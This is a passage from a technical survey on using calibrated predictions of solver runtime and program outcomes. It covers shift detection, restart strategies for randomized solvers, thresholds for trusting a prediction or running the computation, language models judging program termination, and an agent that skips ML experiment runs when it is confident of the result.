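A detector of unfamiliar inputs can flag instances where the old calibration may not apply. It might measure the distance from a new instance to its nearest neighbours in the training data, or use a classifier trained to tell old instances from new ones. Some recalibration methods use the same information to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on networks that locate objects in three dimensions around a car. Under simulated corruption, ordinary recalibration was little better than none, while versions that adjusted for familiarity were consistently better. In tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, a similar adjustment improved calibration considerably on mammograms, worsened it for some methods on tissue images, and had little effect on several other datasets.

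A predictor can be accurate on formulas unlike those it was trained on. For example, a network trained on SR formulas does well on random 3-SAT, so a detector that flagged every random 3-SAT formula would raise many false alarms.

The more serious failure occurs when the answer changes but the input looks familiar. After a concept shift such as a new solver version, the formulas and their features do not change, so a detector that uses only inputs cannot detect the shift. Tasche points out that, in general, the distribution of features and the overall share of each label do not determine how features and labels are related.

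A detector can also miss a difference that its features do not measure. For example, when Fu and colleagues varied the backbone of their formulas, NeuroSAT's accuracy fell sharply as the backbone grew, but a detector based on size and clause ratio would not have distinguished the formulas.

Only new answers can reveal such changes, so a user can keep running a small random sample of instances after recalibration. Suppose a predictor is right 95% of the time, and the user investigates whenever 7 or more of 50 checked predictions are wrong. False alarms then occur in about 1% of checks. If accuracy has dropped to 80%, the check detects the drop about 90% of the time.

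## Restart strategies built on predicted runtime distributions

A randomized solver that has run for a long time without success may finish sooner if it restarts with a new seed. A user can use a predicted runtime distribution to calculate the cutoff, the time after which to restart. The best cutoff often depends on the shortest few percent of runs, so a small error in that part of the prediction can add more runtime than a large error in the mean. On a new instance family, a learned cutoff may stop nearly every run too early. Splitting the time between the learned cutoff and a restart schedule that needs no predictions limits the slowdown.

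### The expected time with a fixed cutoff

*Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) gives the condition under which restarting helps. For some elapsed time τ, the expected remaining time of a run must exceed the expected time of a fresh one:

E[T − τ | T > τ] > E[T]

Exponential runtimes never meet this condition, because the expected remaining time always equals the mean. Heavy-tailed runtimes do meet it, since a run that has lasted a long time will probably last much longer. In such a run, a backtracking solver has usually made a bad early choice and is searching a region without solutions.

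Suppose the solver restarts whenever a run reaches a cutoff c. Each run succeeds with probability P(T ≤ c), so the expected number of runs is 1/P(T ≤ c). The average length of a run is the expected value of the smaller of T and c. Multiplying the two gives the expected total time:

E(c) = E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c)

If a run takes 1 second with probability 0.2 and 1,000 seconds otherwise, the mean runtime without restarts is about 800 seconds. Restarting after 1 second reduces the mean total runtime to 5 seconds, because one run in five succeeds on average.

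On a new family, the probability of a short run might be only 0.0005. Restarting at the same cutoff would then take 2,000 seconds on average, compared with about 1,000 without restarts. The mean runtime differs by only a quarter between the two families, but the expected time with restarts differs by a factor of 400. Calibration of the early part of the distribution therefore matters more than an accurate mean when choosing a cutoff.

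### Errors in the early part of a prediction

The same is true of smoother distributions. The two distributions in the earlier example agree up to 100 seconds. One is a lognormal with a median of 10 seconds and a 10% chance of exceeding 100, and the other has a much heavier tail. Without restarts, the expected time is 50 seconds under the lognormal and infinite under the other, so the tail matters when deciding whether to restart at all. But any cutoff below 100 seconds gives the same expected time under both. The best such cutoff is about 1.2 seconds, when 12% of runs have finished, and the expected total time is then 9.5 seconds.

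This lognormal has a σ of about 1.8. If the predicted median is right but the true σ is 1, only 1.7% of runs finish within the 1.2-second cutoff. Restarting at that cutoff then takes 70 seconds on average, against 16 without restarts. A predicted distribution that is too wide exaggerates the chance of a very short run, although it usually seems the safer error because its intervals still cover the outcomes.

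The optimal cutoff also depends on the type of distribution. In *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, Lorenz (2017) derived optimal cutoffs for the lognormal, Weibull and generalized Pareto distributions. For some Weibull distributions, the calculated optimum is to restart instantly. For example, if the probability of finishing within t seconds is 1 − e^(−√(t/s)), the probability of finishing within a tiny cutoff c is about √(c/s), so the expected number of runs is about √(s/c). Each run takes about c seconds, so the expected total time is about √(cs), which approaches zero as c does. No real solver finishes in zero time, so the formula is wrong for the very short cutoffs that produce this result.

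Lorenz and Nickerl corrected this in *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* by adding a minimum runtime to the Weibull distribution. They studied probSAT, a local-search solver, on satisfiable random 3-SAT formulas with 1,500 to 2,500 variables, and measured runtime in variable flips. The best cutoff for each formula, based on 300 measured runs, gave an average speedup of 1.39 over no restarts. Cutoffs calculated from fitted distributions gave at most 1.30, although at least one of the three distribution types passed a standard test of fit on all but ten of the 1,632 formulas.

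Their full system predicts the distribution from a formula's features, then calculates the cutoff or decides against restarting. On 99 new formulas from the same generator, the average speedup was 1.06. Among the formulas where the system chose to restart, the 33 with the longest runs had an average speedup of 1.22. Prediction errors on a new family of formulas could easily erase gains this small. On one further formula, the solver succeeded within 100 billion flips in 72 of 100 runs with the predicted cutoff and in 28 without restarts.

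When testing their Weibull network, Lorenz and Nickerl left out 5 of 162 formulas because the calculated cutoff was below the predicted minimum runtime. If the minimum is right, a solver with such a cutoff never finishes. They note that their strategy treats each predicted cutoff as exactly right, and suggest that strategies that account for prediction errors could do better.

### The universal sequence

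Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman settled two basic cases in 1993. If the user knows the runtime distribution and runs are independent, no strategy has a lower expected time than the best fixed cutoff. If the user knows nothing about the distribution, the following sequence of cutoffs works reasonably well for all of them:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

After every two runs of one length, the sequence adds a run of twice that length. The first 15 runs consist of eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets a total of 8 units of time. Some length in the sequence is always within a factor of two of the best cutoff, and it gets an equal share of the time. The number of lengths grows with the logarithm of the total time, so if the best cutoff gives an expected time of ℓ, the sequence takes an expected time at most of order ℓ log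 ℓ. No sequence chosen without knowledge of the distribution can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

According to *Dynamic Restart Policies* (Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, 2002), the logarithmic factor can reach two or more orders of magnitude in practice once constant factors are included. The sequence can also be slower than not restarting, as *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (Scaman, 2023) notes. If every run takes exactly 1,000 seconds and the sequence starts at 1 second, it spends 10,240 seconds on shorter runs before trying one that is long enough.

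Scaman describes a 2022 strategy whose expected time is at most a constant times e^(E[ln T]), the geometric mean of the runtime. The geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so this strategy avoids the logarithmic loss. When every run takes 1,000 seconds, the geometric mean is also 1,000 seconds. In the first example above, it is about 250 seconds, far more than the 5 seconds needed with the best cutoff, so the guarantee is weak where restarts help most.

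*Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) describes drawing each cutoff t at random, with probability proportional to 1/t², instead of following the fixed sequence. Cutoffs between 8 and 16 are then about half as common as those between 4 and 8 but twice as long, so each range again gets about the same share of the time.

### Predicting long runs from their first steps

Knowing the runtime distribution does not reveal which runs will be short. Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues (2001), in *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, tried to predict this from a solver's early behaviour. They recorded its first 1,000 choice points, where it picks a value by rule of thumb rather than by deduction. A decision tree then used statistics such as search depth to predict whether the run would be longer than the median.

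On one 34 × 34 table-completion puzzle, the tree was right on 96% of new runs. Trees for ten other puzzles averaged 81%. Each of these trees was trained on 4,000 runs of the puzzle it was tested on, so it would be of no use to someone who wants to solve a puzzle once. A tree trained on one run from each of 4,000 puzzles was 71.5% accurate on new puzzles from the same generator.

The simplest way to use such a prediction is to watch each run for O steps and restart at once unless the model predicts that it will finish within L steps. Let P be the share of runs that finish within L steps, and suppose that none finishes within the first O. If the model is right with probability A on both kinds of run, the expected time is at most

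[O + (L − O)(A·P + (1 − A)(1 − P))] / (A·P)

Suppose O is 1,000, L is 18,000 and P is one half. With 80% accuracy the bound is 23,750 steps, compared with 36,000 for a fixed cutoff at L. If accuracy falls to 50% on a new family, the bound rises to 38,000, slightly worse than the fixed cutoff. This small loss depends on the errors being evenly split. A model that predicts "long" for every run is also right half the time, but it would make the solver restart every 1,000 steps and never finish.

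For the puzzle where accuracy was 96%, Horvitz and colleagues calculated an expected time of 27,000 steps with this kind of policy and 38,000 with the best fixed cutoff.

Kautz and colleagues extended the method by putting the training runs back through the decision tree and measuring the actual runtime distribution in each leaf. This corrects for the tree's errors much as recalibration does. They then searched for the best combination of cutoffs. The table shows expected choice points on new instances from the same generators. Satz is a SAT solver, and the other solver was written for the puzzles.

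| Restart policy | Puzzles, special solver | Puzzles, Satz | Graph colouring, Satz | Delivery planning, Satz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs set by early behaviour | 3,295 | 8,962 | 9,499 | 5,099 |
| Best fixed cutoff | 6,534 | 12,551 | 13,894 | 6,402 |
| Best separate cutoffs for "short" and "long" runs | 17,617 | 12,055 | 14,669 | 6,962 |
| Universal sequence | 12,804 | 29,320 | 38,623 | 17,359 |

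Basing cutoffs on early behaviour took 20–50% less time than using the best fixed cutoff. Choosing the best cutoff separately for runs predicted to be short and runs predicted to be long did much worse on the first set of puzzles. The best policies immediately abandoned runs predicted to be long, because starting a fresh run is usually a better use of the time, even though a long run may have a sensible cutoff of its own.

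Predictions were much more accurate when the model observed the solver for 100 choice points instead of 10, but the restart policies that used only 10 had the lowest expected times. The observation period takes time in every run, including those the solver abandons.

Haim and Walsh (2009), in *Online Estimation of SAT Solving Runtime*, made similar predictions during search in clause-learning SAT solvers, estimating the remaining runtime after various numbers of backtracks. Satisfiable formulas were harder to predict, because the search ends abruptly when it finds a solution. Using predictions from earlier restarts improved later ones only modestly. In separate work, they used machine learning to choose among several fixed restart strategies, including the universal sequence. This limits the harm from a wrong prediction, because the model selects only from strategies that people have already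 designed.

### Repeated runs on one instance

The policies that Kautz and colleagues tested started each new run on a different instance, so the solver could give up on a hard one. A user who needs one particular instance solved cannot switch to another. Kautz and colleagues give an example in which half the runs take 10 steps and half take 100. If each run is independently short or long, restarting after 10 steps is best and takes 20 steps on average. But if half the instances always take 10 steps and the other half always take 100, a 10-step cutoff never solves the longer ones.

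Each failed run is then evidence about the instance. Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz (2002), in *Restart Policies with Dependence among Runs*, developed a method that uses this evidence. It starts with a probability dᵢ that the instance belongs to class i, whose runtime distribution is known. If qᵢ(t) is the probability that a run in that class finishes within t, a failure at cutoff t changes the probabilities to

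dᵢ′ = dᵢ(1 − qᵢ(t)) / Σ dⱼ(1 − qⱼ(t))

Dynamic programming finds the best next cutoff for every possible set of probabilities. It compares the immediate runtime of each cutoff with the expected runtime of continuing after a failure.

Suppose an instance has a 95% chance of belonging to the first family above, where the short-run probability is 0.2, and a 5% chance of belonging to the second, where it is 0.0005. The chance that the instance belongs to the first family falls to 18% after 20 failed 1-second runs and to 2% after 30. A solver that makes up to 30 short attempts and then lets a run finish takes about 6 seconds on average in the first family and just over 1,000 in the second. Both averages are close to the best result for that family, but the strategy requires the second family's distribution to be among the classes.

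*Hardness-Aware Restart Policies* (2003), by the same three researchers, tested the method on new instances. Each of four problem sets had 800 training and 200 test instances, with 1,000 runs on each. The researchers grouped the training instances by median runtime and trained a decision tree to predict an instance's group from the start of a run. The table gives the expected number of choice points needed to solve a test instance.

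| Restart policy | Puzzles, special solver | Puzzles, Satz | Graph colouring, Satz | Delivery planning, Satz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed cutoff for the training set | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Updated beliefs, four groups, no tree | 93,797 | 68,720 | 19,542 | 13,238 |
| Updated beliefs, two groups, with tree | 78,959 | 52,636 | 18,475 | 8,772 |
| Universal sequence | 191,060 | 120,363 | 64,793 | 23,723 |
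| Best cutoff for each test instance | 33,869 | 30,084 | 15,083 | 4,005 |

Restarting at the fixed cutoff failed to solve some test instances in each of the four sets, even though the test and training instances came from the same source. The cutoff was so low that runs on some hard instances had little chance of finishing. The expected times are calculated from recorded runs, so an instance counts as impossible if none of its 1,000 runs finished before the cutoff, even though the true chance of a run finishing in time might be one in several thousand.

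Updating beliefs after failures avoided this problem and, in most cases, took less than half as long as the universal sequence. The last row requires the runtime distribution of each test instance, which a user would not have. A perfectly calibrated prediction from a network such as DistNet would provide it. On the first set of puzzles, perfectly calibrated predictions could save up to 57% of the time that the best learned policy took. Eggensperger and colleagues, as well as Tuero and Buro, name restarts as a use for their predictions.

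In *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007) look for a single sequence of cutoffs that does well on average over a set of instances. If half the instances come from each of the two example families, a fixed 1-second cutoff averages about 1,000 seconds and running without restarts averages about 900. The schedule of 30 short runs followed by an uninterrupted one averages about 510. Streeter and colleagues give algorithms for finding nearly optimal schedules, and online algorithms that keep adapting the schedule as new instances arrive. They also give bounds on how well a schedule learned from training instances will do on new ones. Such bounds normally assume that the training and new instances come from the same population.

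### Limiting the loss from a wrong cutoff

A user who doubts a learned cutoff can alternate between it and the universal sequence, pausing each while the other runs. If the learned strategy gets a share s of the time, the expected total is at most about

min(E_learned / s, E_universal / (1 − s))

because the solver stops as soon as either strategy succeeds. Equal shares at most double the time of the better strategy. Giving 90% of the time to the learned cutoff adds at most 11% to its expected time when it is right, but the total can reach ten times that of the universal sequence when it is wrong. For a constant share, the total stays within a logarithmic factor of the best cutoff even if the prediction is worthless.

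The table applies this to the 1-second cutoff from the first example, with equal shares and a universal sequence that starts at 1 second. All times are expected values in seconds, and those for the two combinations are upper bounds.

| Strategy | 1 s in 20% of runs, otherwise 1,000 s | 1 s in 0.05% of runs, otherwise 1,000 s | Always 1,000 s | 20 s in 20% of runs, otherwise endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
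| No restarts | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Infinite |
| Learned 1 s cutoff | 5 | 2,000 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Universal sequence | 7 | 6,500 | 11,200 | 760 |
| Cutoff and universal sequence | 10 | 4,000 | 22,500 | 1,520 |
| Cutoff and one uninterrupted run | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Infinite |

The universal sequence is not always the better fallback, since the wrong cutoff is still three times as fast in the second column. When every run eventually ends, alternating with a single uninterrupted run gives a tighter bound. The universal sequence is the only fallback here that also works in the last column, where the learned cutoff is too short and a run without a cutoff may never end.

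Equal shares waste time if one strategy is consistently better. Gagliolo and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Learning Restart Strategies*, use a bandit algorithm to adjust the shares over a series of problems according to past performance. They combine a fixed strategy that has a guaranteed bound with cutoffs calculated from a model of the runtime distribution, which they update after each problem. They prove a bound on the combined method's performance, and in tests with a SAT solver it quickly approached the best achievable time. If the learned cutoffs were slow on a new family of problems, the bandit algorithm would gradually shift time to the fixed strategy while the model learned from the new runs.

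A prediction can also scale a universal sequence without replacing it. Wu and van Beek (2007), in *On Universal Restart Strategies for Backtracking Search*, multiply every cutoff by a learned constant and, for sequences that grow geometrically, also learn the growth factor. This improved performance on real instruction-scheduling problems and preserved the sequences' worst-case guarantees.

The predicted scale can still be wrong by a large factor. With a starting cutoff of 1,000 seconds, the universal sequence solves the "always 1,000 seconds" family on its first run, 11 times as fast as with a 1-second start. On the family where a fifth of runs take 1 second, the same starting cutoff takes about 800 seconds instead of 7. Starting too low slows the search by only a logarithmic factor, while starting too high can lose nearly all the benefit of restarting, so a lower starting cutoff is safer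 when the prediction is uncertain.

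## Choosing between trusting a prediction, abstaining and running the computation

A user with a prediction can trust it and skip the run, run the computation, or abstain by answering "unknown". The best choice depends on how likely the prediction is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do and how long the run would take. If the predictor is overconfident on a new instance family, the user will skip runs that would have been worth the time.

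### The threshold for running

Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of a run that settles the answer. Trusting the prediction costs (1 − p)L on average, so the user should run the computation when

(1 − p)L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L

If a wrong prediction carries a loss of 100 and running the computation carries a loss of 10, trusting a prediction is better than running the computation only when the prediction is more than 90% likely to be right. A stated confidence of 95% would mean an expected loss of 5 if it were accurate, so the user trusts the prediction. If such predictions are right only 70% of the time, the expected loss is 30, three times the loss from running the computation.

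Underconfidence is less harmful in this example. If a prediction is 97% reliable but has a stated confidence of 80%, it leads to an unnecessary run, which incurs a loss of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 3. Underconfidence can waste at most c, the loss from one run, while overconfidence can waste up to L − c, or 90 here. A miscalibrated score does no harm when the stated and true probabilities fall on the same side of the threshold, as when the stated probability is 99% and the true one is 92%.

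Calibration prevents bad decisions, but how much a predictor can save depends on discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose running an instance incurs a loss of 10 and trusting a wrong answer incurs a loss of 100. A predictor that is right 85% of the time and gives every answer 85% confidence is calibrated, but trusting it incurs an expected loss of 15, so the user runs every instance. A second calibrated predictor has the same overall accuracy but gives 99% confidence to half the instances and 71% to the rest. The user trusts the first half and runs the second, which reduces the average loss from 10 to 5.5.

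Abstaining also has a penalty, such as the inconvenience of having no answer. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer, 10 for a run and 4 for abstaining. The user should then trust predictions that are more than 96% likely to be correct, abstain on the others and never run the computation. If the penalty for abstaining is higher than for a run, abstaining makes sense only when the run might not finish.

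### Runs with a time limit

A run that reaches its time limit costs money and may leave the user no wiser. Suppose the user falls back on the prediction after a timeout. With a time limit κ and a price of r per unit of time, the run is worth

F(κ)(1 − p)L − r E[min(T, κ)]

where T is the runtime and F(κ) the probability of finishing within the limit. Suppose p is 70%, an error costs 100, and computing costs 1 per minute. Half the runs take 1 minute and half take 1,000. The mean runtime is about 500 minutes, which makes running look far too expensive. But a run with a 1-minute limit costs 1 and has a 50% chance of removing an expected loss of 30, so it is worth 14.

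The formula assumes that the prediction is equally reliable whether or not the run finishes. In the earlier example of timeout bias, the predictor was right on 57 of the 60 runs that finished and on 24 of the 40 that did not. With the overall accuracy of 81%, the formula gives the finished runs a value of 0.6 × 19 = 11.4 per instance. Their actual value is 3 per instance, because those runs correct only three errors and the other 16 are on instances that timed out.

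*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) gives a general theory of how to value uncertain runtimes. In its opening example, algorithm A solves 99 of 100 problems in a second each and has not solved the last after 10 days. Algorithm B has solved none of the 100 after running for 10 days on each. Most people would prefer A, but either algorithm could have the lower mean runtime, depending on how long the unfinished runs would have taken.

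From six assumptions about rational preferences, they prove that a user should rank algorithms by the expected value of a utility function. The utility of finishing at time t with a limit of κ is the probability p(t, κ) that makes the user indifferent between two options. One is a certain solution at time t. The other is a gamble that gives an instant solution with probability p(t, κ) and otherwise uses up the whole limit for nothing. If a solution is worth v and each second costs α, this gives

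p(t, κ) = (v + α(κ − t)) / (v + ακ) for t < κ, and 0 otherwise

The value of a limited run given above has the same form, with v equal to (1 − p)L, the expected loss that an answer would remove. Ranking algorithms by their average runtime up to the limit corresponds to v = 0, meaning that solving the problem is worth nothing. The timeout penalties that Tornede and colleagues tuned also give finishing some value.

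Often the deadline is uncertain as well. If the user knows only its average, κ₀, Graham and colleagues recommend giving a run of length t the utility e^(−t/κ₀), which comes from the least informative distribution of deadlines with that average. A run that lasts far beyond κ₀ then has almost no utility, so its exact length hardly matters. For an average deadline of 60 seconds, their bound implies that 666 runs, each capped at 3 minutes, are enough to estimate an algorithm's expected utility to within 0.1 with 95% probability. This holds even if the mean runtime is infinite, but only for instances drawn from the same population.

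The choice of utility function can change which solver setting is best. Graham and colleagues compared 972 parameter settings of the solver Minisat on about 20,000 formulas. In the worst case, the best setting under one utility function achieved 63% of the best possible utility under another.

### The value of a partial computation

A computation can be informative before it finishes. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz proposed weighing the benefit of more computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. Russell and Wefald developed the idea for game-playing programs and then more generally in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treated each step of a search as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the final decision, minus a penalty for the time the step takes.

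Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, applied this approach to theorem proving. Their prover assumes that the premises are true and the conclusion false, then searches for an assignment of truth values that fits. Finding one refutes the theorem immediately, while proving the theorem requires searching the whole space. If the search has found nothing so far, the probability that the theorem is true is

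π / (π + q(1 − π))

where π is the share of true theorems in the population and q is the chance that the search would have found nothing yet if the theorem were false.

They measured both quantities on 750 small random problems, of which 30% were true theorems. For false theorems, the chance of having found no counterexample after 40% of the search was 0.2. Finding none by then therefore raises the probability of truth from 30% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 68%. With a heuristic that reordered the search, the chance fell to 0.08 and the probability of truth rose to 84%, because failing to find a counterexample is stronger evidence of truth when the search is better at finding them.

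The same formula can be used to decide when to stop searching. Suppose either kind of mistake counts as a loss of 100, and q falls from 0.2 to 0.05 between 40% and 70% of the search. Accepting the theorem at 40% has an expected loss of 32. Continuing to 70% would reduce this to 8 on average, so the user should continue if the extra computation counts as a loss of 15, which is less than the reduction of 24. If the search reaches 70% without finding a counterexample, the chance of error is about 10%. Finishing the search would then add a loss of another 15 to avoid an expected loss of about 10, so the user should stop and accept the theorem.

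A new family of problems can change both π and q. If only 10% of its theorems are true, the probability that a theorem is true when 40% of the search has found no counterexample falls from 68% to 36%. If π is unchanged but counterexamples usually appear late, so that q is still 0.9 at that point, the probability is 32%. A user who kept the old values would be overconfident and accept many false theorems.

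Looking only one step ahead can also make a search stop too early. A single step often cannot change the decision, so its value seems zero, even though 1,000 steps might change it. Russell and Wefald show in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that evaluating each step as if it were the last is not valid in general. Their Othello program still used this shortcut and soundly beat a standard search while examining far fewer positions.

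Finding the best sequence of computations usually takes too much computation. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) calls the exact value of a computation intractable to calculate and presents a method that learns to approximate it from two easier quantities, the value of one more step and the value of knowing the answer for certain. The true value lies between them. In the simple rule above, knowing the answer for certain is worth (1 − p)L, so no run can be worth more than that.

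### Abstaining on program termination

Running a program cannot always show whether it terminates. A program still running after a week might stop a minute later, and one that stops on a given input might run forever on another. No algorithm can correctly decide termination for every program, so verification tools sometimes have to return "unknown".

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested language models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, a competition for verification tools. The models had to decide whether each program terminates on all inputs. If they predicted that it does not, they also had to supply a witness, a description of an infinite execution that a separate program can check. The competition's scoring punishes errors heavily:

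| Answer | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Terminates | +2 | −32 |
| Does not terminate, valid witness | +1 | −16 |
| Does not terminate, invalid witness | 0 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

One wrong "terminates" cancels 16 correct ones. If the probability that a program terminates is p, the answer "terminates" has an expected score of

2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32

This is positive only if p exceeds 32/34, or 94.1%. The threshold for "does not terminate" is the same (16/17) if the witness is certain to be valid. But only 41% of GPT-5's correct non-termination answers came with a valid witness. If that share applies to a given program, the threshold rises to 16/16.41, or 97.5%.

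Checking the witness before answering would remove the need for this second threshold, so only the answer "terminates" would depend on calibrated confidence. A valid witness proves that the program can run forever. An answer with an invalid witness scores 0 if it is right and −16 if it is wrong, so "unknown" is always at least as good. The check usually takes less than a second.

Sultan and colleagues told the models in the prompt that wrong answers lose points, that a wrong "terminates" loses the most, and that they should abstain when unsure. The prompt did not give the point values, so the models could not have calculated the threshold. Most rarely abstained, so the researchers also tried a stricter rule. They sampled ten answers, ignored any that were "unknown", and submitted an answer only if the rest all agreed. Otherwise they submitted "unknown". The table compares this rule with submitting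 a single answer. The models date from 2024 (GPT-4o) and 2025 (the others), and current ones are far more capable.

| Model | Score, single answer | Score, unanimity | "Unknown", single answer | "Unknown", unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| Code World Model | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
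| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

The best conventional tool, PROTON, scored 3,685 out of a maximum of 4,079. Among the four reasoning models, Qwen3-32B gained the most from the unanimity rule. Its single answers scored barely better than answering "unknown" every time, but with the rule its score came within about 20% of GPT-5's. With single answers, GPT-4o abstained far more often than the other models and still had a large negative score, so a high abstention rate does not show that a model abstains on the right programs.

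The gains depend on how the benchmark scores abstention. Sultan and colleagues also calculated F1, an accuracy measure for each class that here counts "unknown" as an error. The unanimity rule lowered Qwen3-32B's F1 from 0.90 to 0.83 on terminating programs and from 0.78 to 0.59 on the others.

GPT-5's small gain from unanimity directly shows only that its answers were consistent. Sultan and colleagues suggest that the small gain also implies better calibration, but they do not report the share of unanimous answers that are correct, which would be needed to measure calibration.

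As with predicted outputs, unanimity cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model always gives the right answer on 80% of programs, always gives the same wrong answer on 6%, and varies on the other 14%. The unanimity rule abstains on the 14%, and 80/86 = 93% of the remaining answers are right. This is just below the threshold, so a "terminates" answer at that accuracy has an expected score of −0.37, and answering "unknown" on every program would score higher. Taking 100 samples instead of 10 would not help, because the repeated errors would still be unanimous.

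The errors may also cluster in certain kinds of program. GPT-5 failed on almost no programs that mainly involve loops, arrays or recursion, but it failed on 15% of a group of multi-threaded programs, mostly by wrongly predicting that they run forever. Even if unanimous answers are accurate enough over the whole benchmark, their accuracy may fall below the threshold on multi-threaded programs. All the models scored lower on longer programs, so a rule tuned on short programs could trust too many predictions about long ones.

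### Skipping runs in machine-learning experiments

A program that trains a machine-learning model can usually be run, but this can take hours. In *MLE-World* (October 2026), Ko, Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict the result instead, using 497,056 programs that software agents had written for 17 machine-learning competitions. Given a program and a description of its data, the language model predicts what the program will print, including any error message and the validation score, which measures how good the model the program trained is.

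On 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks, the predicted output matched the real one 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger general models that Ko and colleagues tested. The confidence score is the probability of the first predicted token, which indicates the type of error or that there is none. Programs with higher scores had more accurate predictions of every kind, which is evidence of discrimination, but Ko and colleagues do not report a calibration error.

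The confidence score is also not the probability that the whole prediction is right, because a program can finish without an error, as predicted, and still produce a different validation score. Among programs predicted to succeed with at least 90% confidence, 15.5% of the predicted validation scores were off by more than 5%. If the confidence applied to the validation score, at most 10% should have been off by that much.

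Ko and colleagues built MLE-World into an agent that writes four candidate programs at each step and picks or combines them using their predicted results. The agent usually runs the chosen program only if its confidence in the prediction is below a threshold, and otherwise treats the predicted output as if it were real. However, it always runs a program with a new best predicted score, because the final submission must have a real score, and it never runs a program that it predicts will time out.

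The thresholds reflect how long the programs take to run. Programs predicted to succeed take a median of 115 seconds, while those predicted to fail usually crash within about 3 seconds. If acting on a wrong prediction wasted ten minutes, the basic rule would give thresholds of 81% for predicted successes and 99.5% for predicted failures. Ko and colleagues instead chose thresholds by testing three pairs in three-hour trials. They settled on 50% for successes and 56% or 83% for failures, depending on how the agent chose among its candidates.

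The table compares the agents with and without this rule in 12-hour trials on the 17 tasks. Quality is the average percentage of human entries on the competition's leaderboard that the final submission beat.

| How the agent uses its candidates | Hours of real runs, without the rule | With the rule | Quality, without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revises one program repeatedly | 8.29 | 5.68 | 51.3 | 55.4 |
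| Compares programs in pairs | 7.84 | 5.14 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| Combines programs into one | 7.93 | 4.77 | 47.5 | 52.1 |
| Picks the best predicted score | 8.87 | 5.98 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Also favours uncertain programs | 8.90 | 6.22 | 52.1 | 51.1 |

The rule saved 30–40% of the execution time with no clear loss of quality. Most changes in quality were within about one standard error. An agent that ran every program, without MLE-World, used 9.94 hours and reached a quality of 45.4.

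Ko and colleagues tested whether confidence mattered by comparing their confidence rule with one that ran half of the optional programs at random. In eight-hour trials with the agent that picks the best predicted score, the confidence rule used 4.49 hours of execution time and the random rule used 5.54, with almost equal quality. They conclude that the savings depend on which runs the agent skips as well as how many.

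The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because the two rules may have skipped different amounts of work. On the held-out programs, a 50% threshold would skip 99.6% of the execution time spent on predicted successes. A rule that ignored confidence and skipped every predicted success would therefore save about as much on those programs. A random rule that skipped the same total execution time would be a fairer control.

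Timeouts were the model's weakest outcome. It recognized 62% of the programs that timed out or were interrupted, and its predicted output matched the real one for only 46% of them. It recognized every syntax error, since those are visible in the code, but predicting a timeout requires estimating runtime from the size of the model being trained, the amount of data and the number of training passes. A program that unexpectedly times out uses the full time limit. With the confidence rule, timeouts still took 1.71 of the 4.49 hours in the eight-hour trials. If the model wrongly predicts a timeout, the agent never runs the program, so it doesn't discover the mistake.

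### Three tasks left out of training

Ko and colleagues also tested MLE-World on 300 programs for three tasks that were not in its training data. Its predicted output matched the real one 53.3% of the time, compared with 77.9% on new programs for familiar tasks. The programs for unfamiliar tasks were probably not inherently much harder to predict, because the best general model was about as accurate on them (42.1%) as on those for familiar tasks (41.1%), although it used a lower reasoning setting.

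Ko and colleagues report only accuracy on the three unfamiliar tasks, not how confidence changed. They did not run the agent on these tasks, so the savings of 30–40% were measured only on familiar ones. The confidence score refers to the predicted type of error, and accuracy at predicting this fell from 86.4% to 60.3%. Average confidence would have to fall by 26 points to match this drop. If confidence did not fall at all, an agent using a 50% threshold would trust most of its predictions, even though about 40% of the predicted error types would be wrong.

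The agent's own runs would be a poor way to detect this. It mostly runs programs whose predictions have low confidence, so the results provide little evidence about the predictions it trusts. It also runs the programs with the highest predicted scores, but these are a biased sample because the highest predictions are more likely to be overestimates.

Checking a random sample of the trusted predictions, as after recalibration, would avoid both problems and require few runs. Suppose again that each error adds 100 to the user's loss and each run adds 10. Checking 10 of 200 predictions with a stated confidence of 95% then adds 100. If the predictions are really 70% accurate, trusting all 200 leads to a loss about 4,000 higher than running them all. In that case, there is a 62% chance that at least three of the ten checks would find an error, compared with about 1% if the stated confidence were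 correct.
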